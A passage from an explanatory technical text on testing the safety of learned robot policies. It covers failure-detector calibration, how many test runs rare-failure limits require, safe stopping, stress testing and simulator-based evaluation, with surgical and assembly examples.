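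The F1 score measures a detector's performance by combining the share of failures it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On a real robot running the VLA π0 under changed conditions, SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST scored 0.54, averaged over nine alarm settings. A detector that raised an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73, because about 58% of the runs failed. With another VLA, π0-FAST, SAFE scored 0.75, SAFECAST 0.81 and constant alarms 0.77. A detector that stops every run is useless, so its high score partly reflects a weakness of the F1 score. Still, SAFECAST's improvement over SAFE does not make it reliable enough to protect people.

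Rare failures make even a good detector hard to use. Suppose a surgical policy would cause a major injury in 0.28% of operations, the rate for surgeons mentioned earlier, and the detector performed at its four-seed average. In 10,000 operations, it would catch about 26 of 28 failures and raise about 470 false alarms. About 95% of its alarms would be false, so a surgeon might learn to ignore them.

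### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold that limits false alarms without knowing how the detector works inside. Huang and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. Run the policy until there are N successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Record the highest score that the detector gave in each run.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest, and choose an acceptable false alarm rate, α.
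4. Set the threshold at the score in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 19 successful runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. The chance that it ranks highest, and so causes a false alarm, is at most one in 20. With N successful runs, α can't be lower than 1/(N + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 successful runs.

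The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that a team might record. If the 19 runs all happened to have low scores, the threshold would be too low. About one team in seven would have an actual false alarm rate above 10%. More calibration runs reduce this variation.

Successful runs alone can't guarantee a limit on missed failures, because they don't show how failures score. Agia points out that such a guarantee would need failed runs too. A team could set the threshold at the lowest score among N failed runs, so that the chance of missing the next comparable failure is at most 1/(N + 1). To bring that limit down to 1%, the team would need at least 99 failed runs.

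Collecting 99 failures may take a few days in a warehouse. At an injury rate of 0.28%, it would take about 35,000 operations, and 99 patients would be injured. Huang and colleagues had 320 failed runs on the bench, more than enough, but any limit calculated from them would apply only to the same mix of failures in the same conditions. An average can also hide a weakness, as with the wrist-camera detector, which missed seven of 20 misaligned rings but caught nearly everything else.

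Even with enough failures, the two limits may conflict. A threshold low enough to catch the least obvious of 99 failures could also flag many successful runs. The team would then have to accept more false alarms or build a detector that better separates failures from successes.

### When conditions change

The guarantee depends on the calibration runs and the later runs being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint probability. Distribution shift breaks this condition. Suppose a factory calibrates a detector in winter for a 5% false alarm rate. In summer, sunlight raises the scores of successful runs so that 30% of them exceed the threshold and trigger false alarms. A shift can also lower the scores of failed runs, causing missed failures, which are harder to notice than false alarms.

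The policy itself can cause a shift. Huang and colleagues found that successful policy runs had median scores 2.2–8.4% lower than human demonstrations, so they calibrated on policy runs. For the same reason, a team should recalibrate the detector after retraining the policy, replacing a camera or changing the gripper.

SAFECAST includes altered runs in its calibration data to prepare for distribution shift. This helps if the alterations resemble the changes the robot will meet, but Rajaprakash and colleagues don't assume that the altered and original runs are exchangeable, so the usual guarantee doesn't follow. A hospital could calibrate for changes in lighting and still have no assurance about a patient whose ducts are arranged unusually. The detector therefore also needs data covering the conditions it will meet, and it is least dependable in the conditions where the policy most needs checking.

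A team can limit the damage by keeping the operating-domain checks separate from the detector, so that a low failure score can't override them. The team can also track the detector's false alarm rate. A rise from 5% to 15% would suggest that conditions have changed, although a steady rate wouldn't prove that the detector still catches failures.

### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these protections stop the robot, but stopping is not always safe. An arm that stops with a worker's hand trapped under it may keep pressing on the hand. The robot might need to back away slightly, or someone might need to move it manually. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires the instruction handbook to cover moving a robot without drive power.

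A humanoid can't simply cut its power to stop. Ding and colleagues explain that its stopping time depends on where it is in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to finish the step first. In their tests, stopping took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, and the whole response, from a person crossing the light curtain to the robot standing still, took up to about 1.1 seconds.

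At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person would cover 1.76 m in that time. The test workspace was only 3 m by 1.5 m, and this distance doesn't include sensing allowances or the robot's own movement toward the person. A humanoid may therefore need more space around it than a fixed arm doing the same job.

Stopping doesn't end the risk either, because a standing humanoid can still fall if a sensor or motor fails. Ding and colleagues suggest limiting its walking speed and how often it has to stop, and providing physical protection against falls. They also describe a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before a safe stop becomes impossible. The monitor resembles reachability analysis but gives a probability rather than a guarantee.

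In surgery, the safe response changes from moment to moment. Before an instrument touches tissue, the robot can stop or withdraw. If it is pressing on a bleeding vessel, withdrawing would restart the bleeding, so it should keep steady pressure on the vessel until the surgeon takes over. If it is pulling on the gallbladder, freezing could leave the tissue under strain, especially as the patient breathes. The team has to define a fallback for each step of the operation, and the robot has to identify the current step. The model that labeled gallbladder operations for Open-H identified the phase correctly only about 65% of the time, which would be far too unreliable for choosing a fallback.

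False alarms also matter more when stopping can do harm. The earlier rule for asking for help still applies, but the drawbacks of an interruption now include any injury that stopping might cause. In the example with 470 false alarms, only about one alarm in 20 was real. Even if every stop after a real alarm prevented an injury, stopping automatically would be worthwhile only if the average stop did less than about a twentieth as much harm as the injury. If stopping would do more harm than that, the alarm should call the surgeon while the robot holds its position, and the team has to test how long the robot can hold safely.

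## Working out how many test runs are enough

A team that has added limits, filters and alarms around its policy still has to show that the whole system stays within its tolerable failure rate. The most direct way is to run the system many times and count the failures. But if the tolerable rate is low, even a long series of runs without a failure can be very weak evidence that the system meets it.

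### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out a failure rate if a robot with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of a perfect record. The highest rate that remains plausible is then the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

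Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is roughly 3/n. After 100 faultless runs, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If one run fails, the team instead has to solve (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which gives about 4.7/p runs. The table applies both formulas to the invented break-even limits from earlier.

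| Job | Tolerable failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a box | 20% | 14 | 22 |
| Fitting a part beside a worker | 0.2% | About 1,500 | About 2,400 |
| Clipping and cutting a duct | 0.05% | About 6,000 | About 9,500 |

At one run a minute, the packing test takes 15 minutes and the assembly test takes about 25 hours. A surgical team testing ten gallbladders a day would need 600 days.

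A robot that meets the requirement can easily fail a test that allows no failures. An assembly robot with half the permitted failure rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 runs without a failure. For a 90% chance, its failure rate would need to be about 1/28 of the limit. A team that expects its robot to be only a little better than required should plan a longer test that allows some failures.

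This matters most when the policy is judged against surgeons. The 0.05% in the table is a limit on all injuries, but the break-even rule counted only injuries beyond those surgeons already cause. Adding the 0.23% injury rate for ordinary keyhole surgery gives a total limit of 0.28%, and about 1,070 operations without an injury would establish that a policy meets it. However, a policy exactly as safe as surgeons would have only about a 9% chance of completing that many without an injury. A test that gave it an 80% chance of passing would take about 65,000 operations.

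The safety functions of industrial robots would need more test hours than is practical. Showing that a system has at most one dangerous failure per million hours takes about three million hours without a failure, or 500 years for one robot working 6,000 hours a year. A fleet of 1,000 robots could log those hours in six months, but they would have to go into use before anyone had the evidence. Engineers therefore certify these functions from the known failure rates of simple parts.

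### What small studies establish

An exact 95% interval gives the range of success rates that fit a result. If the true rate were at the lower end, a result this good or better would have a 2.5% chance, and if it were at the upper end, a result this bad or worse would have the same chance. The table shows the ranges for several small sets of test runs. The first two rows give a one-sided limit because no runs failed.

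| Result | What is still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| SRT-H's 8 successes on 8 pig gallbladders | Failure rate of up to 31% |
| 12 safe stops in 12 by the small humanoid | Failure rate of up to 22% |
| 3 successes in 4 attempts | Success rate of 19% to 99% |
| 24 successes in 25 attempts | Success rate of 80% to 99.9% |
| 960 successes in 1,000 attempts | Success rate of 95% to 97% |

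SRT-H completed 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders, but counting these as 136 successes instead of eight doesn't strengthen the evidence that it is reliable. After 136 steps without a failure, the failure rate per step could still be 2.2%, and a robot with that rate would fail 31% of 17-step procedures.

Most published results come from small samples. Arkhangelskiy (2026) surveyed 13 papers on vision-language-action models and related policies in *PhAIL*, a public benchmark for robot policies. The evaluations typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals. Seven successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

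### Why 1,500 runs may count as 250

All these calculations assume that runs are independent. Runs on the same tissue, on the same day, with the same operator or with the same object often succeed or fail together. If a test has groups of m runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group, the effective number of runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The divisor is called the design effect. In *PhAIL*, each episode contained about 4.4 successful placements, and their completion times had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.71. Arkhangelskiy estimates the design effect at about 3 using this formula, or 2.25 by fitting it to his statistical test's performance. By these estimates, 100 placements provide about as much information as 33 to 44 independent ones.

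Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. Suppose the assembly team does its 1,500 runs with 30 batches of parts, 50 runs to a batch, and the correlation within a batch is 0.1. The design effect is 5.9, so the test provides about as much information as 250 independent runs. A perfect record would then show only that the failure rate is below about 1.2%, which is six times the limit. More runs with the same batches would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 30/0.1, or 300. The team would need more batches, and it would have to assume a value for the correlation, since a test without failures can't show whether failures cluster.

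Ten clips placed on one gallbladder may show a lot about how steadily a surgical robot places clips, but they cover only one arrangement of the ducts. If the main danger is unusual anatomy, the team should count gallbladders rather than clips, and it should get the gallbladders from many sources.

A change in the room can also affect every run that follows. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions. After someone reorganized the laboratory, it failed all eight runs from the same positions. If its success rate had still been 65% and the runs were independent, the chance of eight straight failures would have been about 1 in 4,400. Testing only before the reorganization would not have revealed this problem, however many runs it included.

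### Why retraining restarts the count

A test result applies to a policy with one particular set of weights, the internal numbers set by training. Further training changes those weights and can change the failure rate. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, tested a towel-folding policy at two points in the same training run. It succeeded in 56% of test runs at the earlier point and 92% at the later one. Retraining can also cause new failures, as when training on Zhang's recovery data turned eight successes into failures.

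A team that retrains its assembly policy every month can repeat a 25-hour test each time. Repeating a surgical test that often isn't feasible if it requires 6,000 gallbladders, so a surgical team has a strong reason to freeze its policy and group improvements into a few large updates.

Repeated attempts also weaken the test. Suppose a team keeps training new versions until one passes, and every version has exactly the failure rate the team wants to rule out. Each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if the team tests ten, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The team should record the failed versions and demand stronger evidence from later ones.

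### Making a comparison fair

Developers often want to know whether a new policy is better than an old one. Lighting, worn parts and the tester's hopes can all distort the answer. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) used a careful procedure on two-armed robots doing jobs such as slicing an apple and setting a breakfast table:

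1. The tester arranges the scene to match a stored picture, which the computer overlays on the live camera image.
2. The computer runs every policy from that starting condition in random order, without telling the tester which is which. The tester resets the scene after each run.
3. The tester answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot dropped the apple.
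4. The tester moves on to the next starting condition.

*The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), which uses a similar procedure, explains that mixing the policies' test runs spreads any drift in lighting, wear or the tester's attention about equally among the policies. If a team tested one policy on Monday and another on Friday, it could mistake a change in conditions for a difference between the policies.

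*A Careful Examination*, the Toyota study, included 1,800 real runs, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Policies first trained on many tasks needed only a third to a fifth as much task data to match policies trained on one task alone. Many of the effects were visible only because the samples were larger than usual, and the paper warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Our assembly team would need nearly 1,800 runs to check one policy for one job.

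Fixed starting conditions are good for comparing policies but can give a misleading estimate of the actual failure rate. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two policies five times from each of five starting positions. Both policies always succeeded from three positions and mostly failed from another, so their overall success rates of 72% and 80% depended on which five positions the researchers picked. The zero-failure bound holds only if the starting conditions are a random sample from the operating domain.

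### Deciding what counts as a failure

A team should write its scoring rules before the test. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of them called the run a failure and the third called it a success. They recommend that the person who designed the task write the rules and someone else apply them, because this exposes gaps in the wording. The tester also shouldn't be the person who recorded the demonstrations, who may know how to arrange the scene to help the robot.

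Scoring errors limit how low a failure rate anyone can measure. When a second group of people checked about 27% of the runs in the Toyota study, they disagreed with the original verdict on success 2.3% of the time. That is accurate enough for comparing success rates around 50%, but it is more than ten times the 0.2% limit for the assembly robot. A team testing for rare harm needs sensors that record contact and force, and at least two people should review any doubtful run.

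Harm also needs to be counted separately from success. In one of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' tests, three policies had to flip and serve a pancake. The least successful policy completed 4 of 23 runs without hitting anything, while another completed 11 of 17 but had collisions in two runs. Ranking these two policies by success alone would favor the one that had collisions.

*PhAIL* found similar differences when four policies moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins. ACT lost 5.7% of items outside the bins, the most of the four, but rarely or never needed a safety stop. The operator stopped 12% to 19% of episodes for SmolVLA, a small VLA, depending on the counting method. The team should count these stops as possible injuries, because the operator may have prevented one.

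A low rate of unsafe actions in testing may not be enough to show that a robot is safe. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that takes two unsafe actions in 1,000 runs near people. Its observed rate is 0.2%, which equals the assembly limit, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.63%.

### Stopping a test early

With an ordinary test, checking the results as they arrive and stopping once they seem clear raises the chance of a wrong conclusion. Suppose the assembly team plans 1,500 faultless runs, sees one failure, and continues to 2,400 runs because the table above allows one failure in that many. A robot exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

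The solution is to divide the 5% between the two chances to pass in advance. If each gets 2.5%, the robot passes after about 1,850 runs with no failures. If it has had exactly one failure by then, it passes after about 2,500 runs, provided there are no more. The total risk of wrongly passing a robot whose failure rate is at the limit stays at 5%, but a robot with no failures needs 350 more runs to pass.

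This is a simple sequential test, one whose rules allow stopping early. STEP, Snyder and colleagues' method for comparing two policies, can stop after any pair of runs. The team chooses a maximum number of runs and an acceptable chance of error. A computer then spreads that chance across the test and works out, for every possible score, whether the team should stop or continue.

| Comparison | Success rates | Pairs of runs before STEP decided |
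|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late in training | 56% and 92% | 19–23 |
| Wiping up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8–13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | No decision after 100 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two VLAs | 68% and 76% | No decision after 100 |

The ranges in the first two rows come from setting the maximum at 50, 200 or 500 runs, so a team loses little by setting a high maximum. For the two carrot comparisons, Snyder and colleagues estimate that a reliable answer would require setting the maximum at about 500 runs per policy.

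Richer scores can reduce the number. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests to measures other than success or failure, and *AnyRank* (2026) uses them to rank several policies. *PhAIL* compares how long policies take to complete each placement. This separated two closely matched pairs of policies with 25 to 30 episodes per object, when success rates could not. By its formula, detecting a five-point gap in success rates takes about 310 to 780 matched pairs, or roughly 600 to 1,500 runs altogether. (Arkhangelskiy gives 600 to 1,500 as the number of pairs, but this is about twice what the formula yields.)

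The top-ranked policy can also depend on the choice of score. On the same *PhAIL* data, four reasonable scores put three different policies first. None of this helps much with rare injuries, since completion times are weak evidence of how often a robot crushes a hand.

### Shared test facilities

Few teams can afford thousands of runs in many places, so several groups are building shared facilities. The largest of these plans is RoboColosseum, a project with the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O’Shei, 2026), the project gives access to more than 100 robots in 140 environments, and its partners plan to offer 10,000 hours of testing and publish every run, including failures.

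At one run a minute, 10,000 hours would allow 600,000 runs. Divided equally among 140 environments and, say, ten policies, that is about 430 runs for each policy in each environment. If none of those runs failed, they would show a failure rate below 0.7%. This would be far better than most current evidence, but still too little for the assembly robot. The published failures may be more useful than the rates, because other teams could use them to decide what to test.

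*RoboArena* (2025) spreads its tests over many sites instead of using a standard setup. Wan and colleagues explain that people compare two policies without knowing which is which, and their preferences produce a ranking. The many sites cover more varied conditions than a single laboratory could, but a ranking doesn't measure how often even the best policy fails.

armnet lets anyone submit a policy for 20 runs on a real two-armed robot that presses buttons. The box of buttons scores each run automatically and the buttons spring back, so nobody has to judge the run or reset the scene. That removes much of the labor, but a perfect score of 20 would still leave a failure rate of up to 14% plausible.

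NVIDIA publishes the raw counts for its RoboLab leaderboard, which scores each policy on three sets of runs (640, 390 and 170), so readers can check whether a lead could be due to chance. On the largest set, two of the listed policies succeeded 314 and 298 times, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about that gap between two equally good policies.

### Ways to manage with fewer runs

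Developers can reasonably object that nobody will run 6,000 test operations, and that counting only failures discards most of the information from each test. Teams can use more of that information in several ways, but each requires an assumption that they have to defend.

The team can count near misses by recording how close the arm came to a worker, not only whether it touched one. Wan and colleagues describe a general version of this measure, the satisfaction margin, which is positive when a run obeys a written rule, negative when it breaks the rule, and near zero when it barely does either. Suppose the arm came within 50 mm of a hand in 60 of 1,500 runs and within 25 mm in 12 of those. If the count falls to a fifth again between 25 mm and contact, the arm would touch a hand in about 2.4 of every 1,500 runs, or 0.16%.

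Extrapolating from near misses to contact assumes that contact is just a more extreme near miss. That may be true of an arm that wanders slightly, but a policy that mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct may place the clip perfectly on the wrong duct, with no near misses beforehand. In a bowl-pushing test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, the margins fell into two separate clusters, one for runs in which the robot touched the bowl and one for runs in which it missed, so extrapolating from one cluster would not have predicted the other.

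**Earlier evidence.** A team can count test runs of a previous version, giving each less weight than a new run. If the old assembly policy completed 3,000 faultless runs and each counts as a quarter of a new run, they are worth 750 runs, and the new policy needs only 750 more. In Bayesian statistics, which combines prior beliefs with new data, this weighted evidence is a prior. A prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, like the one the Toyota studies use for success rates, saves only one run. Any larger saving depends on how similar the two versions are, and the towel-folding result shows that even two versions from the same training run can differ greatly. The team should choose the weight before it sees the new results.

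**Testing the parts separately.** In surgery, an injury requires the policy to choose the wrong duct and the surgeon to miss the error. A team could run about 370 operations without a policy error to show that the policy errs in at most 1% of operations. It could then stage 72 errors and, if surgeons caught them all, show that surgeons miss at most 5%. Together, these results would establish an injury rate below 0.05% at 95% confidence, with about 440 tests instead of 6,000. But the staged errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones. If the policy errs mainly when the anatomy also confuses surgeons, staging errors on ordinary anatomy would make the surgeons look too reliable.

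If simulated and real runs from the same starting conditions usually turn out the same way, a team can measure the success rate in simulation and correct it with fewer real runs than it would otherwise need. With enough simulated runs, a correlation of r between the paired results multiplies the number of real runs needed by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it.

Simulated results can be better or worse than real ones. In *SO-101 Bench*, policies did better in simulation than on the real robot. In *A Careful Examination*, policies did better in reality on two tasks, apparently in one case because the simulator stopped slow runs before they could finish. World models' bias toward success, described earlier, would also make a policy look better than it is.

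When harm is rare, simulation does little to reduce the number of real runs needed. The real failure rate can't be higher than the simulated failure rate plus the share of runs in which the robot fails in reality but succeeds in simulation. Even if a million simulated runs showed that the simulated failure rate was almost zero, the team would still have to show that this share was below 0.2%. Without some other reason to trust the simulator, that takes about 1,500 matched real runs with no such mismatch, as many as testing the robot directly would take.

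## Testing under changed conditions and searching for failures

The results of even a long test without failures apply only to conditions like those tested, so a team also has to vary the conditions and search for combinations that make the policy fail.

### Changing one condition at a time

The simplest test changes one factor and keeps the rest at their normal settings. Many developers use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and LIBERO-Plus, which repeats those tasks under changed conditions. According to *See What Matters* (2026), LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 tests covering seven factors, including the camera's position, the robot's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), Wang, Rao and colleagues ran six current policies on both sets. The table shows success rates for three of them.

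| Policy | Standard tasks | Camera moved | New starting pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97% | 71% | 75% | 86% | 97% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 98% | 64% | 38% | 84% | 95% |
| FastWAM | 97% | 45% | 72% | 67% | 94% |

On the standard tasks, all six policies scored within 1.6 percentage points of each other. π0.5 and FastWAM were almost tied on those tasks, but π0.5 scored 14.6 points higher on average when something other than the wording changed.

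The weakest factor also differs between policies, so a team can't assume that another policy's weaknesses apply to its own. Lighting barely affected these three, but it was the worst factor for the policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026), which succeeded in 53.5% of the lighting tests. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost only 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changed, but 78.8 when the camera moved, which left it with a 9.8% success rate.

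*RoboSeed* (2026) cautions that the factors in LIBERO-Plus differ in difficulty, so a larger drop in performance under one factor doesn't prove that a policy is more sensitive to it. A team should base the size of each change on its operating domain. If a bracket stops the camera from moving more than 2 mm, a 2 mm shift is a more useful test than a view from the other side of the table.

Some changes don't appear in the camera images. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varied 11 properties of the robot and its setup, including the control rate and the gripper pads, and ran each of nine policies 500 times per condition. Training on varied images did not help with faults that left the images unchanged. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) adds delayed and dropped commands. *Colosseum V2* (2026) has 19 changes, one of which removes the instruction. A policy that still does the task without the instruction may never have been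 using it.

### Changing conditions together

Two changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of normal runs, 90% in dim light and 80% with a high table. If the effects were independent, it would succeed in about 76% of runs with both changes (0.95 × 0.90/0.95 × 0.80/0.95). A result of 40% would mean that each change makes the other's effect worse.

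If eight factors can each take four values, there are 448 pairs of values from different factors. Each test sets all eight factors and so covers 28 pairs, which means a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair. One run per pair would reveal a combination that nearly always fails, but would probably miss one that fails in 5% of runs. The tests could also miss a hazard that arises only when three factors combine.

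### The suture-following study

*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* applied such tests to a surgical assistant's job. The researchers recorded 160 demonstrations of a low-cost arm grasping a thread that trailed from a silicone skin pad, totaling less than an hour. They trained 28 models of four policy types, varying the number of demonstrations and the cameras, and tested each model 20 times.

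A blue surgical drape covered the surroundings in every demonstration. For the background test, the researchers removed the drape, exposing the tabletop, instruments and clutter.

| Policy | Both cameras, with drape | Drape removed | Wrist camera only | Side camera only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 50% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Diffusion Policy | 65% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
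| π0 | 75% | 50% | 45% | 15% |

π0's drop without the drape was from 15 successes to 10, which could be chance. The drops for ACT and Diffusion Policy were too large for that. The policies also failed in different ways. π0 and SmolVLA mostly misjudged the distance to the thread, while Diffusion Policy made no coherent attempt in 18 of 20 tests. Near a surgeon's hands, an arm that wanders is probably more dangerous than one that stops a centimeter short.

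The last two columns don't show what would happen if a camera failed during an operation, because the researchers trained separate models on one camera, and those models had learned to work without the other. A model trained on both cameras would probably do worse if it suddenly lost one.

In a live trial on a phantom, π0 handled the thread while a surgeon sewed. It completed 23 of 25 stitches (92%), up from 75% in the controlled tests, partly because the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimeters toward the gripper. But it completed only three of five rounds (60%), each of five stitches, without interrupting the surgeon. For a hospital, the success rate per round may be more relevant than the rate per stitch.

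### Searching for the likeliest failure

All these tests depend on someone choosing the conditions. Adaptive stress testing makes a computer look for them. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, describes it as using reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Applied to a robot that fits parts beside a worker, it would work as follows:

1. A simulator runs the policy. At each step, a second program, the adversary, chooses a disturbance, such as a sudden movement of the worker's hand.
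2. The adversary earns a bonus if the arm hits the hand, and pays a penalty of −log p for each disturbance, where p is its probability.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary to raise its score, and the process repeats.

The penalties add up to the negative log probability of the whole sequence, so the adversary looks for likely ways to cause a collision. If hand movements follow a normal distribution, a movement x standard deviations from the mean adds x²/2 to the penalty. One movement of five standard deviations adds 12.5, while three movements of two standard deviations add 6 in total. The adversary therefore favors the three smaller movements, which are about 665 times as likely.

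This gives developers an example of a failure they can fix, but not a failure rate. It also depends on a realistic simulator and a good model of how people move their hands.

### Predicting failures from edited images

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, look for weaknesses without running the robot in the new conditions. Their program, RoboART, takes these steps:

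1. Take images from the start of normal runs and have an image editor change one factor, such as the color of the table. A vision-language model rejects poor edits.
2. Measure how far each edited image is from the most similar normal images, using the policy's internal representation of them.
3. Set a threshold for this distance so that the share of normal images above it matches the policy's normal failure rate.
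4. Use the share of edited images above the threshold as the predicted failure rate.

The researchers checked the predictions for 12 factors and two grasping policies in more than 500 real trials. The predicted and actual rankings of the factors correlated at 0.8 and 0.7, and the predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points. Raising or lowering the table cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby had little effect. The researchers measured only grasping success, not the danger to the person.

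The predictions were accurate enough to guide data collection. The team recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions. After further training on these demonstrations, one policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions, and two to five times as often under other lighting and backgrounds. But an average error of 10 points is far too large to check a 0.2% limit. RoboART also can't detect a change that doesn't show in an image, such as a heavier object.

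### Sampling near the boundary

ROBOGATE searches for the boundary between conditions where a robot usually succeeds and those where it usually fails. Kim tested a hand-written pick-and-place program, not a learned policy, in a simulator that varied up to eight factors, including friction, the object's mass and the number of obstacles.

In the first stage, the program spread 20,000 runs evenly across the possible conditions, half on each of two robot arms. It then divided the range of each continuous factor into ten parts and kept the parts with success rates of 30–70%. In the second stage, it did 10,000 more runs on one arm within those ranges, with extra runs for heavy, slippery objects. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one computer.

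Kim used the results to fit a risk model. With first-stage data alone, the model gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one 75.4% of the time. Adding second-stage data raised this to 78.0% but also doubled the data for that arm, so the improvement may be due to the extra data rather than the location of the new runs.

The fitted boundary shows friction and mass interacting. For a 50% chance of success, the friction coefficient must be at least

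(1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m),

where m is the mass in kilograms. This gives 0.43 for an object of 0.1 kg and 0.82 for one of 1 kg. (Kim gives 0.62 for the second, which doesn't match the equation.)

A high-stakes team needs a stricter boundary than the 50% line, where the robot fails half the time. The assembly limit is one failure in 500 runs. Under the fitted equation, even the lightest object with the highest friction tested would have only about a 95% chance of success. To find where failures exceed 0.2%, the team would have to search among conditions that look safe, where each failure takes hundreds of runs to find. It would also have to repeat the search on the real robot, which Kim has not yet done.

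### Turning targeted tests into a failure rate

Targeted tests contain far more difficult runs than real use does, so their raw failure rate is too high. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each run:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ wᵢ fᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Here fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is how often its conditions occur in real use, and q(xᵢ) is how often they occur in the test.

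Suppose a policy meets an unusual duct once in 1,000 runs and fails in 20% of those runs. In all other runs it fails 0.01% of the time. Its overall failure rate is

0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0.01% ≈ 0.02% + 0.01% = 0.03%.

The first part takes relatively few runs to measure. If the policy fails in 80 of 400 runs on unusual ducts, its failure rate there is probably between 16% and 24%, so these ducts contribute 0.016% to 0.024% to the total failure rate. Ordinary testing would take about 400,000 runs to include 400 unusual ducts. The second part takes as many runs as before, since showing that it is below 0.01% requires about 30,000 ordinary runs without a failure.

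A mixed test can hide this problem. Suppose a team does 1,000 runs, half of them with unusual ducts, and weights each unusual run at 0.002 and each ordinary run at about 2. About 95% of the time, none of the 500 ordinary runs fails, and the estimate is roughly 0.02%, a third too low. In most of the other cases, a single ordinary failure raises it to about 0.22%. The estimates average 0.03%, which is the true rate, but almost every individual estimate is too low or much too high.

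Targeted tests provide no information about a hazard that nobody listed. If the test never includes the hazard, q is zero and reweighting cannot make up for the missing runs. Only a random sample of real use can reveal such a hazard, and the sample-size bounds then apply in full. The weights also depend on an estimate of how often each listed condition occurs, as in the earlier correction for oversampled hazards.

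### Simulators and world models as test beds

Simulated tests are useful only if their results carry over to real robots. For surgery, the best evidence comes from *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), which trained a world model on recordings from one da Vinci research robot. Each test starts from a real camera image. The policy chooses actions, the world model generates the next 12 frames, and the policy responds to the last one. This repeats until the end of the task, and a second model labels the video as a success or a failure.

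The researchers compared six versions of three policies on four suturing tasks, with ten real trials for each combination. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.72 when people scored the videos and 0.76 when the second model did. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate, so chance in the real tests may explain some of the disagreement. The correlations compare success rates across policies and tasks rather than matched pairs of runs, so a team can't use them in the earlier formula for saving real runs.

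The ranking of policies carried over from simulation to the real world better than the success rates did. For each policy, the researchers found the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulation wrongly ranked above or below it, then averaged these gaps. The average was 10 to 13 percentage points, so the simulation can probably distinguish a good policy from a poor one, but not two similar ones.

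The world model overestimated success rates by 14 to 15 percentage points on average. In one type of error, it showed a needle snapping into a misaligned gripper. A version trained without failed runs overestimated success rates by 32.5 points. On pig gallbladders, the simulation gave eight successes in nine trials and the real robot seven, so the simulation must have turned at least one real failure into a success. A bias of 14 points is 280 times the 0.05% surgical limit, so the model can't be used to check whether a policy meets that limit.

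World models can also underestimate how often a policy succeeds. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared generated videos with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on a two-armed robot. The simulator ranked the policies well, but its predicted success rates were too low. It also correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would hurt the best policy's performance more than a new background or an extra toy on the table. The videos suggested a reason, as they showed the policy going for a more familiar banana when told to pick up a brush.

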